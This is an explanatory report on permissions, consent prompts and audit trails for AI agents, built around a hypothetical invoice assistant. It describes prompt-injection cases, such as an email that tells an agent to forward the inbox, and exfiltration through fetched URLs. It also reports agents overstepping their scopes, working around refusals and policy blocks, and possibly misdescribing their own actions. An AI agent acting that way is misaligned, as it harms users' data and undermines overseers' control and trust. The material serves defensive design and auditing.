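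*Compromise Is Not Consequence* (2026) isolates the effect of the credential by replaying the same request under different permissions. With broad credentials, the test system carried out 1,649 of the sampled requests that went beyond the task. With any of three narrower sets of permissions, it carried out none, which is close to true by definition because each request lay outside those permissions. The paper's separate AgentDojo experiment found low task success, so its clean result on blocking doesn't show that the agents remained useful.

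Excess permissions are common in published agent skills, which are packages of instructions and code that an agent can load for a particular kind of work. *SkillScope* (2026) examined 68,312 skills and classified 6,590 of them, nearly 10%, as taking actions beyond the user's task. Adding constraints prevented about 89% of those actions when they arose, and the skills still completed their legitimate tasks.

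Models may be able to identify the narrowest permission and still not choose it unless asked. Xu showed six models a short list of grants that would all work and asked for the one with the least extra authority. They chose a minimal grant in 99% of 1,708 decisions. A benchmark called FORTIS instead tests which skill a model picks for a job and whether it then stays within that skill's authority. *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (2026) reports that ten leading models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, showed substantial over-privilege on FORTIS.

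### Turning a sentence into a rule

Ana won't write Cedar, so some program has to translate "save the March invoice in the finance folder" into a permission. The easiest method is to ask a language model which scopes a task needs. Zhu and colleagues did this for ten applications, including Gmail, Slack and Dropbox, and compared the answers with the smallest set of scopes that their own program, MiniScope, calculated. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash matched the calculated answer in 70% to 83% of cases, while two open models matched it in 20% to 34%. Most of the three commercial models' errors were requests for too much access.

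The models had received the agent's plan and a table showing which scopes allow which operations. MiniScope avoids their errors by calculating the smallest set of scopes that covers the plan. It added only 1% to 6% to the time a task took. However, it can't be more precise than the scopes a service offers. If the storage company offers only `files:write`, MiniScope will correctly choose it, and the assistant will still be able to overwrite 8,000 files.

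Sharma, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond OAuth*, try to authorize exact calls. They argue that even RFC 9396 can't express some tasks in advance. If a user asks an agent to pay a quarter of a bank balance, nobody knows the amount until the bank returns the balance. Their system, PAuth, works like this:

1. The user approves the text of the task, and each server involved receives it.
2. Each server has a language model translate the text into a short program, from which ordinary code works out the calls to expect. For Ana, the file server would expect a save to the finance folder, with the attachment of the matching message as its content.
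3. The mail server signs the attachment it returns, together with a record of where it came from.
4. The file server compares the assistant's call with the expected one. If the folder is wrong or the file isn't the signed attachment, it asks Ana.

This restricts what the assistant saves as well as where it saves it, which none of the five forms above does.

In a test on 100 tasks, PAuth stopped all 634 calls that deviated from them, for example by changing the recipient of a payment. With the tasks' original wording, it authorized 71 of the 100 without asking the user again. The other 29 left out something the server needed, such as the time of a restaurant reminder. After the tasks were rewritten to fill these gaps, PAuth authorized all 100.

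So the rules were reliable when the sentences were complete, and people who knew what the system needed had completed them. In use, the assistant would probably rewrite Ana's request and ask her to check it. Sharma and colleagues assume that users review every task carefully, so one careful reading replaces several approvals. PAuth is also less private, because it sends Ana's request to every participating server, while MCP normally keeps it in the host.

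Work on access rules for organisations also suggests that the difficult part is understanding the written sentence. *Structured Decomposition for Reliable LLM-Generated Access Control Policies* (2026) tested a system on 372 written access requirements and concluded that models have more trouble interpreting a requirement than writing the code for it. Software can catch some coding errors automatically. In *Reparo* (2026), Cedar's validator flagged eight statements from one model that were still invalid after attempted repair. But a validator would accept a correctly written rule that gives access to the wrong folder.

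### Harmless permissions that combine badly

Suppose Ana gives the assistant `mail:read` on Monday to find an invoice and `mail:send` on Thursday to remind a customer about a payment. The assistant needs both scopes to disclose her private mail, one to read it and the other to send it. Once it has both, it can send any of her 12,000 messages to anyone, though neither scope's name indicates this.

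In an example from Shi and colleagues, a user asks an agent to summarise recent emails, and one of them contains an instruction to forward the inbox to an outside address. The agent forwards the inbox and then delivers the summary, so the user sees a finished task and may not notice anything wrong.

An agent could also disclose private text without sending mail, by sharing a file or by putting the text in the address of a web page it fetches. Even under Ana's narrow permission, the assistant could disclose information if an outside accountant can read the finance folder, but only what it can read in the three March messages.

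An agent with 20 permissions has 190 possible pairs of permissions, and few people would check them all. A reviewer could first mark the permissions that let the agent read private material and those that let it send material out. If there are five of the first kind and four of the second, only 20 pairs combine the two. The reviewer needs a list of all the agent's permissions on every service, because the mail provider has no record of what the storage company has granted.

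The danger also exists when two agents hold the permissions separately, if one can pass text to the other. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (2026) proposes checking for such combinations across an organisation's agents before deployment, so that the organisation can add approval steps or redesign the permissions. In their review, Surapani and colleagues name limits on combined permissions as one of the two main gaps in existing systems.

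One remedy is to restrict where information may go. For instance, once the assistant has read private mail, it may send messages only to Ana. Sharma and colleagues describe two systems, CaMeL and FIDES, that enforce such rules by tracking data as it moves between tools. The rule would prevent the theft of the inbox, but it would also stop the assistant from answering a supplier's question, so Ana would need to approve exceptions.

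### Are detailed permissions too many to read?

If the storage company created a separate scope for each combination of 40 folders, four actions and three durations, it would have 480 scopes. Sharma and colleagues use this kind of growth to argue that finer scopes can't solve the problem. They are right about scopes, but their objection doesn't apply to structured permissions. One permission type with fields for the folder, action and duration covers all 480 cases, and Ana reads only the one she is asked to approve.

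A template can turn those fields into a sentence, such as "Create up to 1 file in Finance until 10:05". If the software fills the template from the same fields that the server enforces, the sentence will match the rule unless the template is wrong. RFC 9396 suggests that authorization servers support a separate display module for each type, which leaves room for such templates. It doesn't provide the wording or any evidence of how well people understand it.

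Detailed permissions could also mean more interruptions. There is better evidence that software can limit these:

- **Grouping.** Zhu and colleagues simulated three months of Gmail requests. When MiniScope grouped operations by scope, a simulated user faced a quarter as many confirmations as when the system asked about each operation.
- **Asking only about expansions.** In Progent's AgentDojo tests, only 6% of rule changes widened the agent's permissions and so needed approval.
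- **Approving the task.** In PAuth's tests, 44 of the 100 tasks involved at least three calls, which one approval of a clearly worded task could cover.

Grouping permissions reduces the number of prompts but makes each approval less precise. If Ana approves the mail-reading group so that the assistant can open one invoice, the assistant can read every message. Zhu and colleagues chose this tradeoff because they feared that people would approve a long series of detailed requests without reading them. They simulated users with simple fixed strategies and a language model, so their experiment can't show whether people would understand the prompts, only how many there would be.

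Generated summaries are riskier than templates because a model may describe a rule incorrectly. A second model can catch many of these mistakes. *Extracting Next Generation Access Control Policies from Natural Language Using LLMs* (2026) asked a model whether written requirements supported the rules that software had extracted from them. The researchers planted 650 errors, including rules that covered a broader resource than the requirement did, and the model found 94.6% of them. The extraction software's own most common error left the model with no rule to judge, but simpler fixed checks were designed to catch it. The experiment didn't involve agents, but it supports using a model alongside fixed checks to verify a summary. For permissions with few fields, a template is simpler and doesn't need a second model.

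### Can anyone trust a read-only label?

An MCP server can mark a tool with `readOnlyHint` to indicate that it doesn't change anything. Under the specification, clients should not trust such labels unless they trust the server. This is sensible because the label and the tool come from the same developer, who can deliberately put the label on a tool that deletes files, or add a write operation and forget to update the label. MiniScope has the same weakness, since its guarantee holds only if tools behave as their specifications describe.

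Names chosen by large vendors need checking too. Xu counts 61 operations that change something under Google's `cloud-platform.read-only`. Xu identified them by request type and operation name, so some may be harmless. Zhu and colleagues found that `Mail.Read`, one of Microsoft's Outlook permissions, is not a smaller version of `Mail.ReadWrite`, although the names suggest it is.

It is safer to give the tool a credential that the storage company accepts only for reading. Ana's company can test this by trying to save a file in a trial account with the credential and checking that the storage company refuses. The label is still useful for sorting tools and deciding when to ask Ana, as long as a wrong label can't give the tool more access.

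Even an accurate label covers only what a tool changes. A tool that fetches web pages may change nothing and still send the contents of Ana's mail to a stranger by including them in the web address it requests.

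## Do people understand the permissions they give to agents?

Even a legible permission request doesn't protect a user who clicks "Allow" without reading it. Approval works as a check only if the user notices the request, understands it and is willing to refuse. Researchers studied all three conditions on phones long before anyone asked the same questions about AI agents.

### History: Android phones and Google accounts

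In 2012, Android phones listed an app's permissions once, during installation, and users could accept them all or cancel. *Android Permissions*, by Felt, Ha and colleagues, surveyed 308 Android users online and observed 25 others as they installed apps. About 17% of each group looked at the permissions during an installation. In the observed group, 42% didn't know the list existed.

Of the 302 people who answered the survey's three questions about what permissions allow, eight got all three right. An answer counted as right only if it included every correct choice and no wrong ones, and 53% of answers included at least one correct choice. Many people knew roughly what a permission concerned but misjudged how much it allowed. For example, the permission to place phone calls appeared under the heading "Services that cost you money", and almost as many people thought it let an app charge their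 credit card as thought it let the app make calls.

A fifth of the observed users could describe a time when they had cancelled an installation because of the permissions.

Another problem with OAuth approval pages is that the access continues after people forget they granted it. *Security and Privacy Perceptions of Third-Party Application Access for Google Accounts* (Balash, Wu and colleagues, 2021) surveyed 432 Google users, of whom 52% remembered giving an outside app access to their account. In a second survey, 214 of them installed a browser extension that read their list of connected apps. Two thirds had at least one connected app, and 79% said they rarely or never reviewed the list. They worried more about apps seeing personal details such as an email address than about apps that could read their mail or files. The researchers suggest that people assumed Google had vetted the apps.

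The more recent *OAuthHub* (2026) found much better comprehension. Between 91% and 97% of participants understood that ordinary OAuth permissions would give Zoom, Uber and Notability full access to their data. This doesn't contradict the Android results, because the question was easier and the researchers had drawn attention to the request, whereas someone installing an app is thinking about the app. People often don't look at permission requests, but they can apparently understand a broad one when they do.

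### How often do people approve an agent's requests?

The largest published figures come from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. In manual mode, it asks before running commands or changing files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accepted 93% of these prompts, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) put the figure at 97%.

A high approval rate doesn't prove that reviewers are careless. If 99 of 100 requests are harmless, an attentive reviewer will approve 99% of them. Researchers have to include harmful requests deliberately to test whether people notice them.

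Anthropic tested whether people would refuse a dangerous permission request, using 1,053 paid professional testers on a coding task. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Anthropic's automated reviewer blocked the same command in 937 cases (89%), including 800 that the tester had approved. Testers refused six that the reviewer had allowed, and neither caught the remaining 110.

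About 17% of testers who saw the dangerous command early in a session refused it, compared with about 5% of those who had already seen 50 or more prompts. Each tester saw only one planted command, so this compares different people rather than the same people as they tired. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the result, because it was about to make automated review the default. The testers had none of their own code at risk, so they may have been less careful than at work. Even so, a refusal rate this low is hard to explain by the setting alone.

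Anthropic reports that 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that bypasses permission checks. By June 2026, almost half of active command-line users had written a rule that let some shell commands run without a permission prompt.

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) provides better, independent evidence of people's judgement. In the study, 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an agent through a simulated day. The agent attempted 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group, which had to approve or refuse every action, approved 94% of the actions the task required and 40% of the others, so they could often tell the two apart. In this group, 88% approved an unrequested call to the airport to confirm a flight, but only 35% let the agent read private messages.

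The two experiments measured different things, since people may welcome a phone call they didn't request but shouldn't welcome a dangerous command. Having only 18 prompts to read probably also helped Yan's participants, as did the plain-language description of each action, which included the data, recipient or amount involved.

### Can people say what they approved?

There is less evidence on how well people understand agent permissions than phone permissions. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. In the survey, 73% believed they fully understood what their agents did, but nearly half of the interviewees described their understanding as partial or absent. The study did not test these beliefs, so it doesn't show how many of the 73% would pass a quiz like the Android one.

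Of the 107 people who answered the survey's permission questions, about 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% skimmed them and 21% approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. People tend to overstate their own diligence, so the true figures may be worse.

Reading a prompt carefully doesn't help if it omits what the action will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports about agents and users' files. Weaknesses in user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, users had turned on automatic approval, and in 31, the prompt showed a command but not its effect on the files. For example, `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code the script contains to run. Because people usually file reports only when something goes wrong, this sample can't be used to estimate how common such prompts are.

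Users can also be wrong about when an agent will ask for permission. In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) tried five commercial agents in May and June 2026. The Claude chatbot sometimes created an email draft without asking, even when set to "Needs approval". The only other settings were "Always allow" and "Blocked", so users could not make it ask every time.

A refusal can be just as unclear. One developer told Salerno and colleagues that a coding agent stopped asking after several refusals and continued the task another way, and the developer couldn't tell whether this respected the earlier refusals. Salerno and colleagues recommend that products let people choose between refusing one action and ruling out a whole approach. For instance, if Ana refuses to let her assistant read a colleague's mailbox, she probably doesn't want it to find the same messages in a backup.

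### The arithmetic of interruption

Anthropic estimates that permission prompts ask developers for dozens or hundreds of security decisions a day. Suppose Ana's assistant makes 200 calls in an eight-hour day, using 12 tools to complete 25 tasks. Twenty of the calls are consequential, such as deleting a file or paying a supplier. In Yan's study, people who reviewed every action spent about 142 seconds on 18 of them, or 7.9 seconds each. At that speed, a working week looks like this:

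| Ana approves | Prompts on Monday | Prompts, Monday to Friday | Time that week | What one approval covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every call | 200 | 1,000 | 2 hours 12 minutes | One call |
| Each tool, once | 12 | 12 | 1.6 minutes | Every later call to that tool |
| Each task | 25 | 125 | 16 minutes | Eight calls on average |
| Each consequential call | 20 | 100 | 13 minutes | One call, while 900 others run without a prompt |

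If Ana has to approve every call, she gets a prompt every 2.4 minutes. Approval per tool takes the least time because she makes the fewest decisions. If she approves `save_file` on Monday, it can overwrite any file it can reach on Friday without another prompt. The approval times per tool and per task are probably too low, since a broader request should take longer to consider.

Fewer prompts should also help Ana catch a dangerous call, though perhaps not by much. Suppose one of Monday's 200 calls is dangerous and Ana, like Anthropic's testers, has a 17% chance of catching it in the first 50 prompts and a 5% chance after that. If the call is equally likely to come at any point, her overall chance is 8%. If she reviews only the 20 consequential calls and the dangerous one is among them, her chance rises to 17%, which means she would still approve it five times out of six. This rough calculation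 relies on results for coding commands, but it suggests that a product also has to make each request easier to judge.

### Who decides under the alternatives?

Every way to reduce the prompts gives some of Ana's decisions to somebody else, or moves them to another time:

| Arrangement | Who exercises judgement | What Ana still decides |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts for consequential acts only | Whoever sorts the acts, then Ana | The acts on the list |
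| Ana's own standing rules | Ana, before she knows the cases | Anything she marked "ask" |
| Approval on a separate device | Ana | Each request sent to the device |
| Approval by an administrator | The administrator, before the task exists | Whether to use the agent |
| Automated review | A model, under its developer's rules | Whatever the model passes to her |

People already concentrate on consequential actions. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 77% said they take more care when checking requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges. The researchers suggest that a prompt also show whether the user can undo the action. The assistant could then create a new file without asking Ana but ask before it replaces an old one.

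But someone has to sort the acts correctly. Yan's program used a language model to sort tools by their consequences, based on their names, descriptions and input formats. In a simulation of rules that banned a whole category, it missed 14% of the tools in the banned category and blocked 4% of the others. If the program classed a deletion tool as harmless, Ana would never see a prompt for it.

**Standing rules.** Another of Yan's groups, with 35 people, set rules before the day began. Each person chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, which left most decisions for later. They saw about 11 prompts instead of 18 but didn't reliably save time once Yan counted the time spent setting the rules.

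Participants who set their own rules blocked only 40% of the actions that went beyond the task, compared with 60% for the group that reviewed everything. When such an action reached them as a prompt, they approved it 67% of the time. The study doesn't establish why, partly because their rules determined which prompts they saw. They still felt about as much in control as the other groups, so a user's sense of control is poor evidence that a permission system works.

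**A separate device.** Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication (CIBA) is an OpenID standard that lets a program request approval without opening a page in the user's browser:

1. The assistant's client sends the authorization server a request that identifies Ana and the scopes it wants.
2. The server contacts a device that Ana has already registered, usually her phone. The request can include a short message, such as a reference number, to help her match it to the task.
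3. Ana approves or refuses on the phone.
4. The client checks back for the result, or the server notifies it. If she approved, the client receives a token.

CIBA suits an agent that works while Ana is away from her desk. Because she approves requests on a separate device, an agent that controls her laptop's browser can't press the approval button. But she may be deciding an hour after she gave the instruction, with only a few words on a small screen to remind her of it. The standard specifies how the request reaches her, but the product's designers decide how often to ask and how clearly. Her approval also produces a token, so one approval may cover many calls unless the token has narrow scopes and expires soon. None of the user studies above tested approval of an agent's requests on a separate device.

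South recommends that an administrator approve access centrally, which MCP's enterprise extension allows, to reduce consent fatigue. People with consent fatigue have seen so many requests that they stop reading them, and South expects people to face thousands as agents multiply. But South warns that broad approval in advance conflicts with least privilege. The administrator may understand the file server's security far better than Ana does, but know much less than she does about which invoice she needs.

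According to Anthropic, Claude Code's auto mode first uses fixed rules to allow low-risk actions, such as reading a file. A model reviews the rest before they run. It receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the tools' results. This keeps the agent's arguments and any instructions planted in web pages from reaching the reviewer. A quick first pass flags suspicious actions, and a slower second pass reconsiders them.

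In Anthropic's tests, this system blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary tool calls by its staff. It missed about nine (17%) of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone too far, but the sample is too small for a precise rate. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the model recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, it might treat a request to clean up some proposed code changes as permission to overwrite their history.

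Later results look better. In an outside evaluation that Anthropic commissioned, none of 720 prompt-injection attacks succeeded against its models in auto mode. But this is weak evidence of how well the reviewer works, because only 0.09% of attacks succeeded against Anthropic's latest models without auto mode. Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on several plans in August and has since announced the same change for most Claude apps, though the published tests cover only Claude Code. It still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

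Automated review can also select which actions a person should review. In Yan's third group, a model allowed eight of the 18 actions and passed the other ten to the participants, including all seven that went beyond the task. Participants still approved those seven actions 46% of the time.

A system could instead learn from Ana's past answers. *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (2025) studied how people make such decisions so that software could decide for them. Salerno and colleagues caution that people may approve requests repeatedly because they are tired or facing a deadline. If Ana approved requests without thinking, a system trained on her answers would learn to approve things she had never considered.

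### Has consent become a formality?

Critics of consent prompts are largely right about coding agents that ask for approval of one command after another. In a test, 86% of testers approved planted commands, and some developers have switched the prompts off. A record of a user's approval in such a system shows that they clicked a button, but it is weak evidence that they agreed to what happened next.

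Defenders argue that people still respond well to requests that are rare, specific and well timed. Claude Code asks users to approve plans before work starts, as well as individual permission requests. According to Anthropic, users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of permission requests. Users may reject many plans because the work would be poor rather than unsafe, but they are reading them. Yan's participants also refused unrequested actions far more often than necessary ones. In *OAuthHub*, people were more willing to approve narrow requests than broad ones, so they were paying attention to how much access they gave.

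A study of people supervising agents on their own accounts for months, with only a few clear requests a week, would settle the matter, but neither side has one. Yan's results come from about two minutes of decisions with nothing at stake, and people still approved 40% of the actions they hadn't asked for. That rate is too high to rely on a prompt alone before a large payment or a permanent deletion, so these actions should also have a fixed limit or a second reviewer.

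Prompts are more useful for questions that only the user can answer. If the finance folder already contains a March invoice from the same supplier, neither an administrator nor an automated reviewer can tell whether the new invoice is a correction or a duplicate. Ana probably knows, so the assistant has good reason to interrupt her.

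## What can an auditor reconstruct from the records?

Suppose Ana approved the save in April. In June, a colleague finds the wrong amount on the March invoice, and the company's auditor has to work out how the file got into the finance folder. Ana barely remembers the prompt, so the auditor must rely on the audit trail, the records used to establish who did what and on whose authority. What those records show depends largely on the credential the agent used.

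### One save, three log lines

Every service has its own log format, but the storage company might record the same save in these ways:

```
With Ana's session
10:03:12  user=ana@company.example  action=save_file
          object=/finance/march-invoice.pdf  result=ok

With a shared API key
10:03:12  key=office-assistant-prod  action=save_file
          object=/finance/march-invoice.pdf  result=ok

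With a delegated token
10:03:12  user=ana@company.example  agent=invoice-assistant
          scope=files:write  action=save_file
          object=/finance/march-invoice.pdf  result=ok
```

| Question | Ana's session | Shared API key | Delegated token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which file did the caller save, and when? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Whose authority did the caller use? | Ana's | The key owner's, with no user named | Ana's |
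| Did an agent make the call? | Unknown | Probably | Yes |
| Which agent? | Unknown | Unknown | The invoice assistant |
| Which permission allowed it? | Unknown | Unknown | `files:write` |
| Which task was it part of? | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Did Ana ask for it? | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

The session line is the most likely to mislead, because it looks complete. It names Ana, so an auditor may conclude that she saved the file herself. The gap in the API key line is at least obvious.

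Both of the weaker arrangements are common. Security Point Break's *AI Agent Overload* (2026) describes a survey in which 43% of organisations relied on shared or generic service accounts for agents, and 31% said agents sometimes worked under a human user's identity. Aembit, an identity vendor, commissioned the survey from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association. The association's press release, *More Than Two-Thirds of Organizations Cannot Clearly Distinguish AI Agent from Human*, gives the figure as 68%. Security Point Break words the same finding less strongly, describing the 68% as unable to tell the two apart "very clearly".

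### Nine fields

To answer the remaining questions, a record needs a time, a unique ID and these nine fields:

| Field | In Ana's case | What the auditor can't tell without it |
|---|---|---|
| User | `ana@company.example` | Whose authority the agent used |
| Agent | `invoice-assistant`, session `sess-7f3a` | Which deployment to correct and which run to examine |
| Task | `task-58`, file the March invoice | Which other actions belonged to the same work |
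| Permission relied on | `grant-212`, create 1 file in Finance until 10:05 | What limits applied at that moment |
| Tool | `save_file` | Which operation ran |
| Arguments | The folder, the file name and a hash of the file | What the agent saved, and whether the file has changed since |
| Decision | Allowed, after Ana's approval | Whether anything checked the call |
| Result | New file created | Whether the call succeeded |
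| Parent action | `e-103`, reading the supplier's message | What led to the save |

The permission field should contain the permission's full terms or point to an archived copy, because by June the storage company may have changed what `files:write` covers.

A missing field can make a rule impossible to check. Suppose a company forbids agents to share finance files without a person's approval, but its log has no field for approvals. An auditor can't tell from the log whether any share broke the rule. Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026) prove this in general in *Auditable Agents* and call such a rule undecidable from the record. They admit that the result isn't deep, but it shows why a company should list the rules it wants to check before it chooses its log fields.

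The decision field matters for refused calls too. In an example from Nian and colleagues, a policy check blocks an agent's email, the agent rewrites it, and a person approves the second version. A log of only successful actions would show one approved email, so an auditor couldn't see that the agent might have worked around the policy. *SARC* (Besanson, 2026), a working paper on building rules into agents, proposes logging which rules applied to each action, where the software checked them, the outcome and the response.

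### Who should write the record?

The program that allows or refuses the call should write the record, because it has checked the token and has the call's actual arguments and outcome. For Ana's save, that program is the file server, or a gateway if her company uses one.

The agent's own account is weaker evidence because a language model may describe its actions incorrectly, and an attacker who controls the agent can make it report a routine save when it has overwritten the original invoice. Surapani and colleagues note that a cybersecurity centre at NIST, the US standards agency, has called for logs that agent systems can't tamper with.

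However, the file server doesn't have the task or the parent action, because MCP keeps Ana's conversation in the host, so the agent's side has to supply those two fields. *Observability for Delegated Execution in Agentic AI Systems* (Mishra and Sharad, 2026) separates fields by source. The gateway is the trusted source for the user, the agent, the time and the tool's address. It treats anything the agent supplies, such as a task label, as an unverified hint. If the two conflict, the gateway's version takes precedence, and the log can record the conflict as a warning sign.

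The auditor could then accept that Ana's assistant saved the file at 10:03, but would treat `task-58` as the assistant's claim until the host's records confirmed it.

### Measuring how much of the chain survives

When one agent passes work to another, the log should identify every party involved. Nian and colleagues propose two measures of how well a log does this. Each action has a responsibility chain, which runs from whatever carried out the action back to the person who started the work. For a save by the filing agent, the chain is the filing agent, the invoice assistant and Ana, though a full chain could also include tools and services.

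The auditor follows the chain until the first name that the log doesn't supply. Names beyond that gap don't count.

```
Attribution Completeness (AC)    =  actions with every name recovered / all relevant actions
Attribution Chain Depth (ACD)    =  names recovered before the first gap / all relevant actions
```

Here are ten invented actions:

| Actions | True chain | Names in the log | Names that count |
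|---|---|---|---|
| 1–4: the assistant reads mail with a delegated token | Assistant, Ana | Assistant, Ana | 2 of 2 each |
| 5–6: the filing agent saves files with a nested token | Filing agent, assistant, Ana | All three | 3 of 3 each |
| 7–8: the same, but the authorization server has dropped the assistant | Filing agent, assistant, Ana | Filing agent, Ana | 1 of 3 each |
| 9: the assistant saves a file in Ana's session | Assistant, Ana | Ana | 0 of 2 |
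| 10: the assistant saves a file with a shared key | Assistant, Ana | Neither | 0 of 2 |

An auditor can recover the whole chain from the log for six of the ten actions, so AC is 0.6. The auditor can recover 4 × 2 + 2 × 3 + 2 × 1 = 16 names before any gap, so ACD is 16/10 = 1.6. The true chains contain 24 names, an average of 2.4 per action.

Under a strict reading of the definition, actions 9 and 10 get the same score. An auditor would much prefer action 9, because they could ask Ana about it. The measures count whether the records identify the program that acted, but not whether they identify the responsible person beyond a gap.

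ACD also needs a comparison with the true average, because a company could raise its score by adding another well-logged agent to every task without closing any of its gaps. Calculating either number requires knowing the true chains. That is feasible in a test with planned actions, but an investigator in June doesn't have that information.

Nian and colleagues report no value of AC or ACD for any system. Their evidence on related questions all comes from their own tools. Their code scanner reported 617 security weaknesses in six open-source agent projects, 64% of which involved tools that accept unchecked input from the model, but these findings don't measure logs. The scanner can also raise many false alarms. In a separate scan of the OpenClaw assistant, the scanner's automatic sorting classed 615 of 680 findings as likely false positives, mostly because OpenClaw deliberately gives its extensions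 wide access.

A second tool, Aegis, checks each call before it runs and writes a signed record. It added a median of 8.3 milliseconds per call, while a model takes seconds to respond, which is good evidence that detailed logging need not slow agents down. But Aegis records the immediate caller and its session, not the full chain, so for actions 7 and 8 it would miss the same names that the log does.

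The third tool hides statistical signals in the text that agents generate. An auditor with the right key can use these signals to estimate which agent wrote which passage, even if the logs disappear. In tests with four to six agents, the tool attributed 82% to 87% of the text correctly. In a harder test that removed every agent identifier, it attributed only 22% to 24% correctly, compared with at most 4% for other methods. The signals help only if someone added them when the agents wrote the text, and they can't show who saved a file.

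### Two tasks at the same time

Even a log that names Ana and her assistant on every line can leave the auditor guessing. Suppose Ana gives the assistant two jobs at 10:00. One is to file the March invoice, and the other is to prepare the quarter's costs for an outside accountant. The log shows:

```
10:01  read   the supplier's message
10:02  read   /finance/costs-q1.xlsx
10:03  save   /finance/march-invoice.pdf
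10:04  share  /finance with accountant@outside.example
```

The share may belong to the accountant's job, or an instruction in the supplier's message may have caused it. Both explanations fit these four lines. Mishra and Sharad prove that this problem arises whenever the records don't show which delegation each action belonged to. At least two different assignments of actions to delegations then produce exactly the same records, and no later analysis can establish for certain which is right.

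Tracing software links each call to the call that triggered it. But one task may start several unrelated sequences of calls, especially if the agent retries a step or works on several steps at once, so the trace doesn't always show which calls belong to the same task.

Mishra and Sharad's gateway gives each delegation an ID and attaches it to every call. When an agent passes work on, the new delegation also carries its parent's ID. The gateway translates each service's operations into common verbs, such as read, write and share, and doesn't store prompts or file contents. An auditor can then ask directly:

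- Which resources did this delegation reach, including through other agents, and how sensitive were they?
- Which agents acted under it, and which actions were the work of sub-agents?
- Did anything leave the organisation, and what led to that?

An auditor can't answer all of these questions from the format's required fields alone. The resource and outcome fields are optional, so a minimal record could show that the assistant tried to write to a file for Ana, but not which file or whether the write succeeded.

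Mishra and Sharad tested the design by simulating 10,000 users and 100,000 agents. Grouping the records by trace recovered a median of 6% of each delegation's actions when agents ran subtasks in parallel, and 4% when retries were frequent. It recovered every action in the simulation of cooperating agents, but only because each delegation in that simulation happened to stay within a single trace.

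The paper's own system was guaranteed a perfect score because the gateway that attached the IDs also recorded the correct answers. The score excludes actions that bypassed the gateway. The paper's text and results table also list different rival methods for some of the other figures, so those comparisons deserve little weight.

A small deployment with real tool calls gives a better idea of the overhead. The gateway added 247 bytes to each record and less than 0.3 milliseconds to 95% of calls. By the researchers' count, expressing an audit question took one to three steps, compared with six to 14 using ordinary logs. Both researchers work for Splunk, a Cisco company that sells log-analysis software.

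### The attribution gap and the 28% figure

Surapani and colleagues use the term "attribution gap" when a call passes authentication but nobody can trace it to a task a person authorised. They consider such a call more dangerous than an unauthenticated one, because its credential is valid and it passes every formal check.

The audit trail can break in several ways. Agents may write records in different formats and with unsynchronised clocks. An agent in the middle may discard or summarise the original request before passing the work on. A system may have deleted its logs before anyone investigates. If the storage provider keeps its logs for 30 days, for instance, the auditor in June can't trace a save made in April beyond the company's own systems.

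Surapani and colleagues cite a survey in which 28% of organisations could trace agent actions to a human sponsor in all their environments. They infer that, if the survey is representative, about three quarters of deployments lack this ability.

In Cloud Security Alliance's *The Visibility Gap in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026), 28% of respondents could reliably trace actions "to a human or system" in all environments, 46% could do so in some, 9% couldn't do it at all, and 16% were unsure. A summary by Strata, an identity vendor, gives the same 28% figure but uses the narrower phrase "a human sponsor". Strata financed the survey and helped write the questionnaire, according to a Cloud Security Alliance press release (2026).

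The share of organisations that can trace every action to a person may be below 28%, because tracing it to a system also counted. Only 9% reported having no tracing at all. The 285 respondents, IT and security staff who answered in September and October 2025, were judging their own organisations and weren't asked to trace an action.

### Granted, used and needed

An auditor can also use the records to check whether an agent's permissions fit its job. This means comparing what the company granted, what the agent used and what the job needed. Suppose the invoice assistant's records for April look like this:

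| Permission | Granted | Calls in April | Needed | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read the supplier's mail | Yes | 31 | Yes | None |
| Create files in Finance | Yes | 24 | Yes | None |
| Move files in Finance | Yes | 0 | No | Unused grant |
| Share files in Finance | Yes | 1 | No | Unexpected use |
| Read the supplier list | No | 6, all refused | Yes | Missing grant |

The company can remove the permission to move files, which the assistant has no use for and an attacker could exploit. The single share needs investigation, so the auditor would open its record and follow its parent action to find out whether Ana had asked for it. The refusals are also worth fixing, because a colleague who gets impatient with them might give the assistant a key with broader permissions.

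Legible permissions make this comparison possible. If the assistant held only `files:write`, the auditor would see one permission that the job needed and the assistant used 25 times, and nothing would look wrong. The tool names in the log would still show the share action, but the auditor would have to look up what the scope covered in April to learn that the assistant could also move files.

Software can fill in the columns for permissions granted and used, but a person has to decide which permissions the job needs. A permission that goes unused for a month may still be necessary, because the assistant may need to move files when the company closes its accounts in December. The review period should cover a full cycle of the work.

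Many companies would struggle to fill in the granted column too. In the Strata-funded survey, only 21% kept a real-time register of their agents, and a company can't list the permissions of an agent it doesn't know about. Unexpected use also appears to be common. Zenity's *More Than Half of Organizations Experience AI Agent Scope Violations* reports that agents had exceeded their intended permissions at 53% of organisations in another Cloud Security Alliance survey. Zenity commissioned that survey and sells security software for agents.

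### Can someone change the log?

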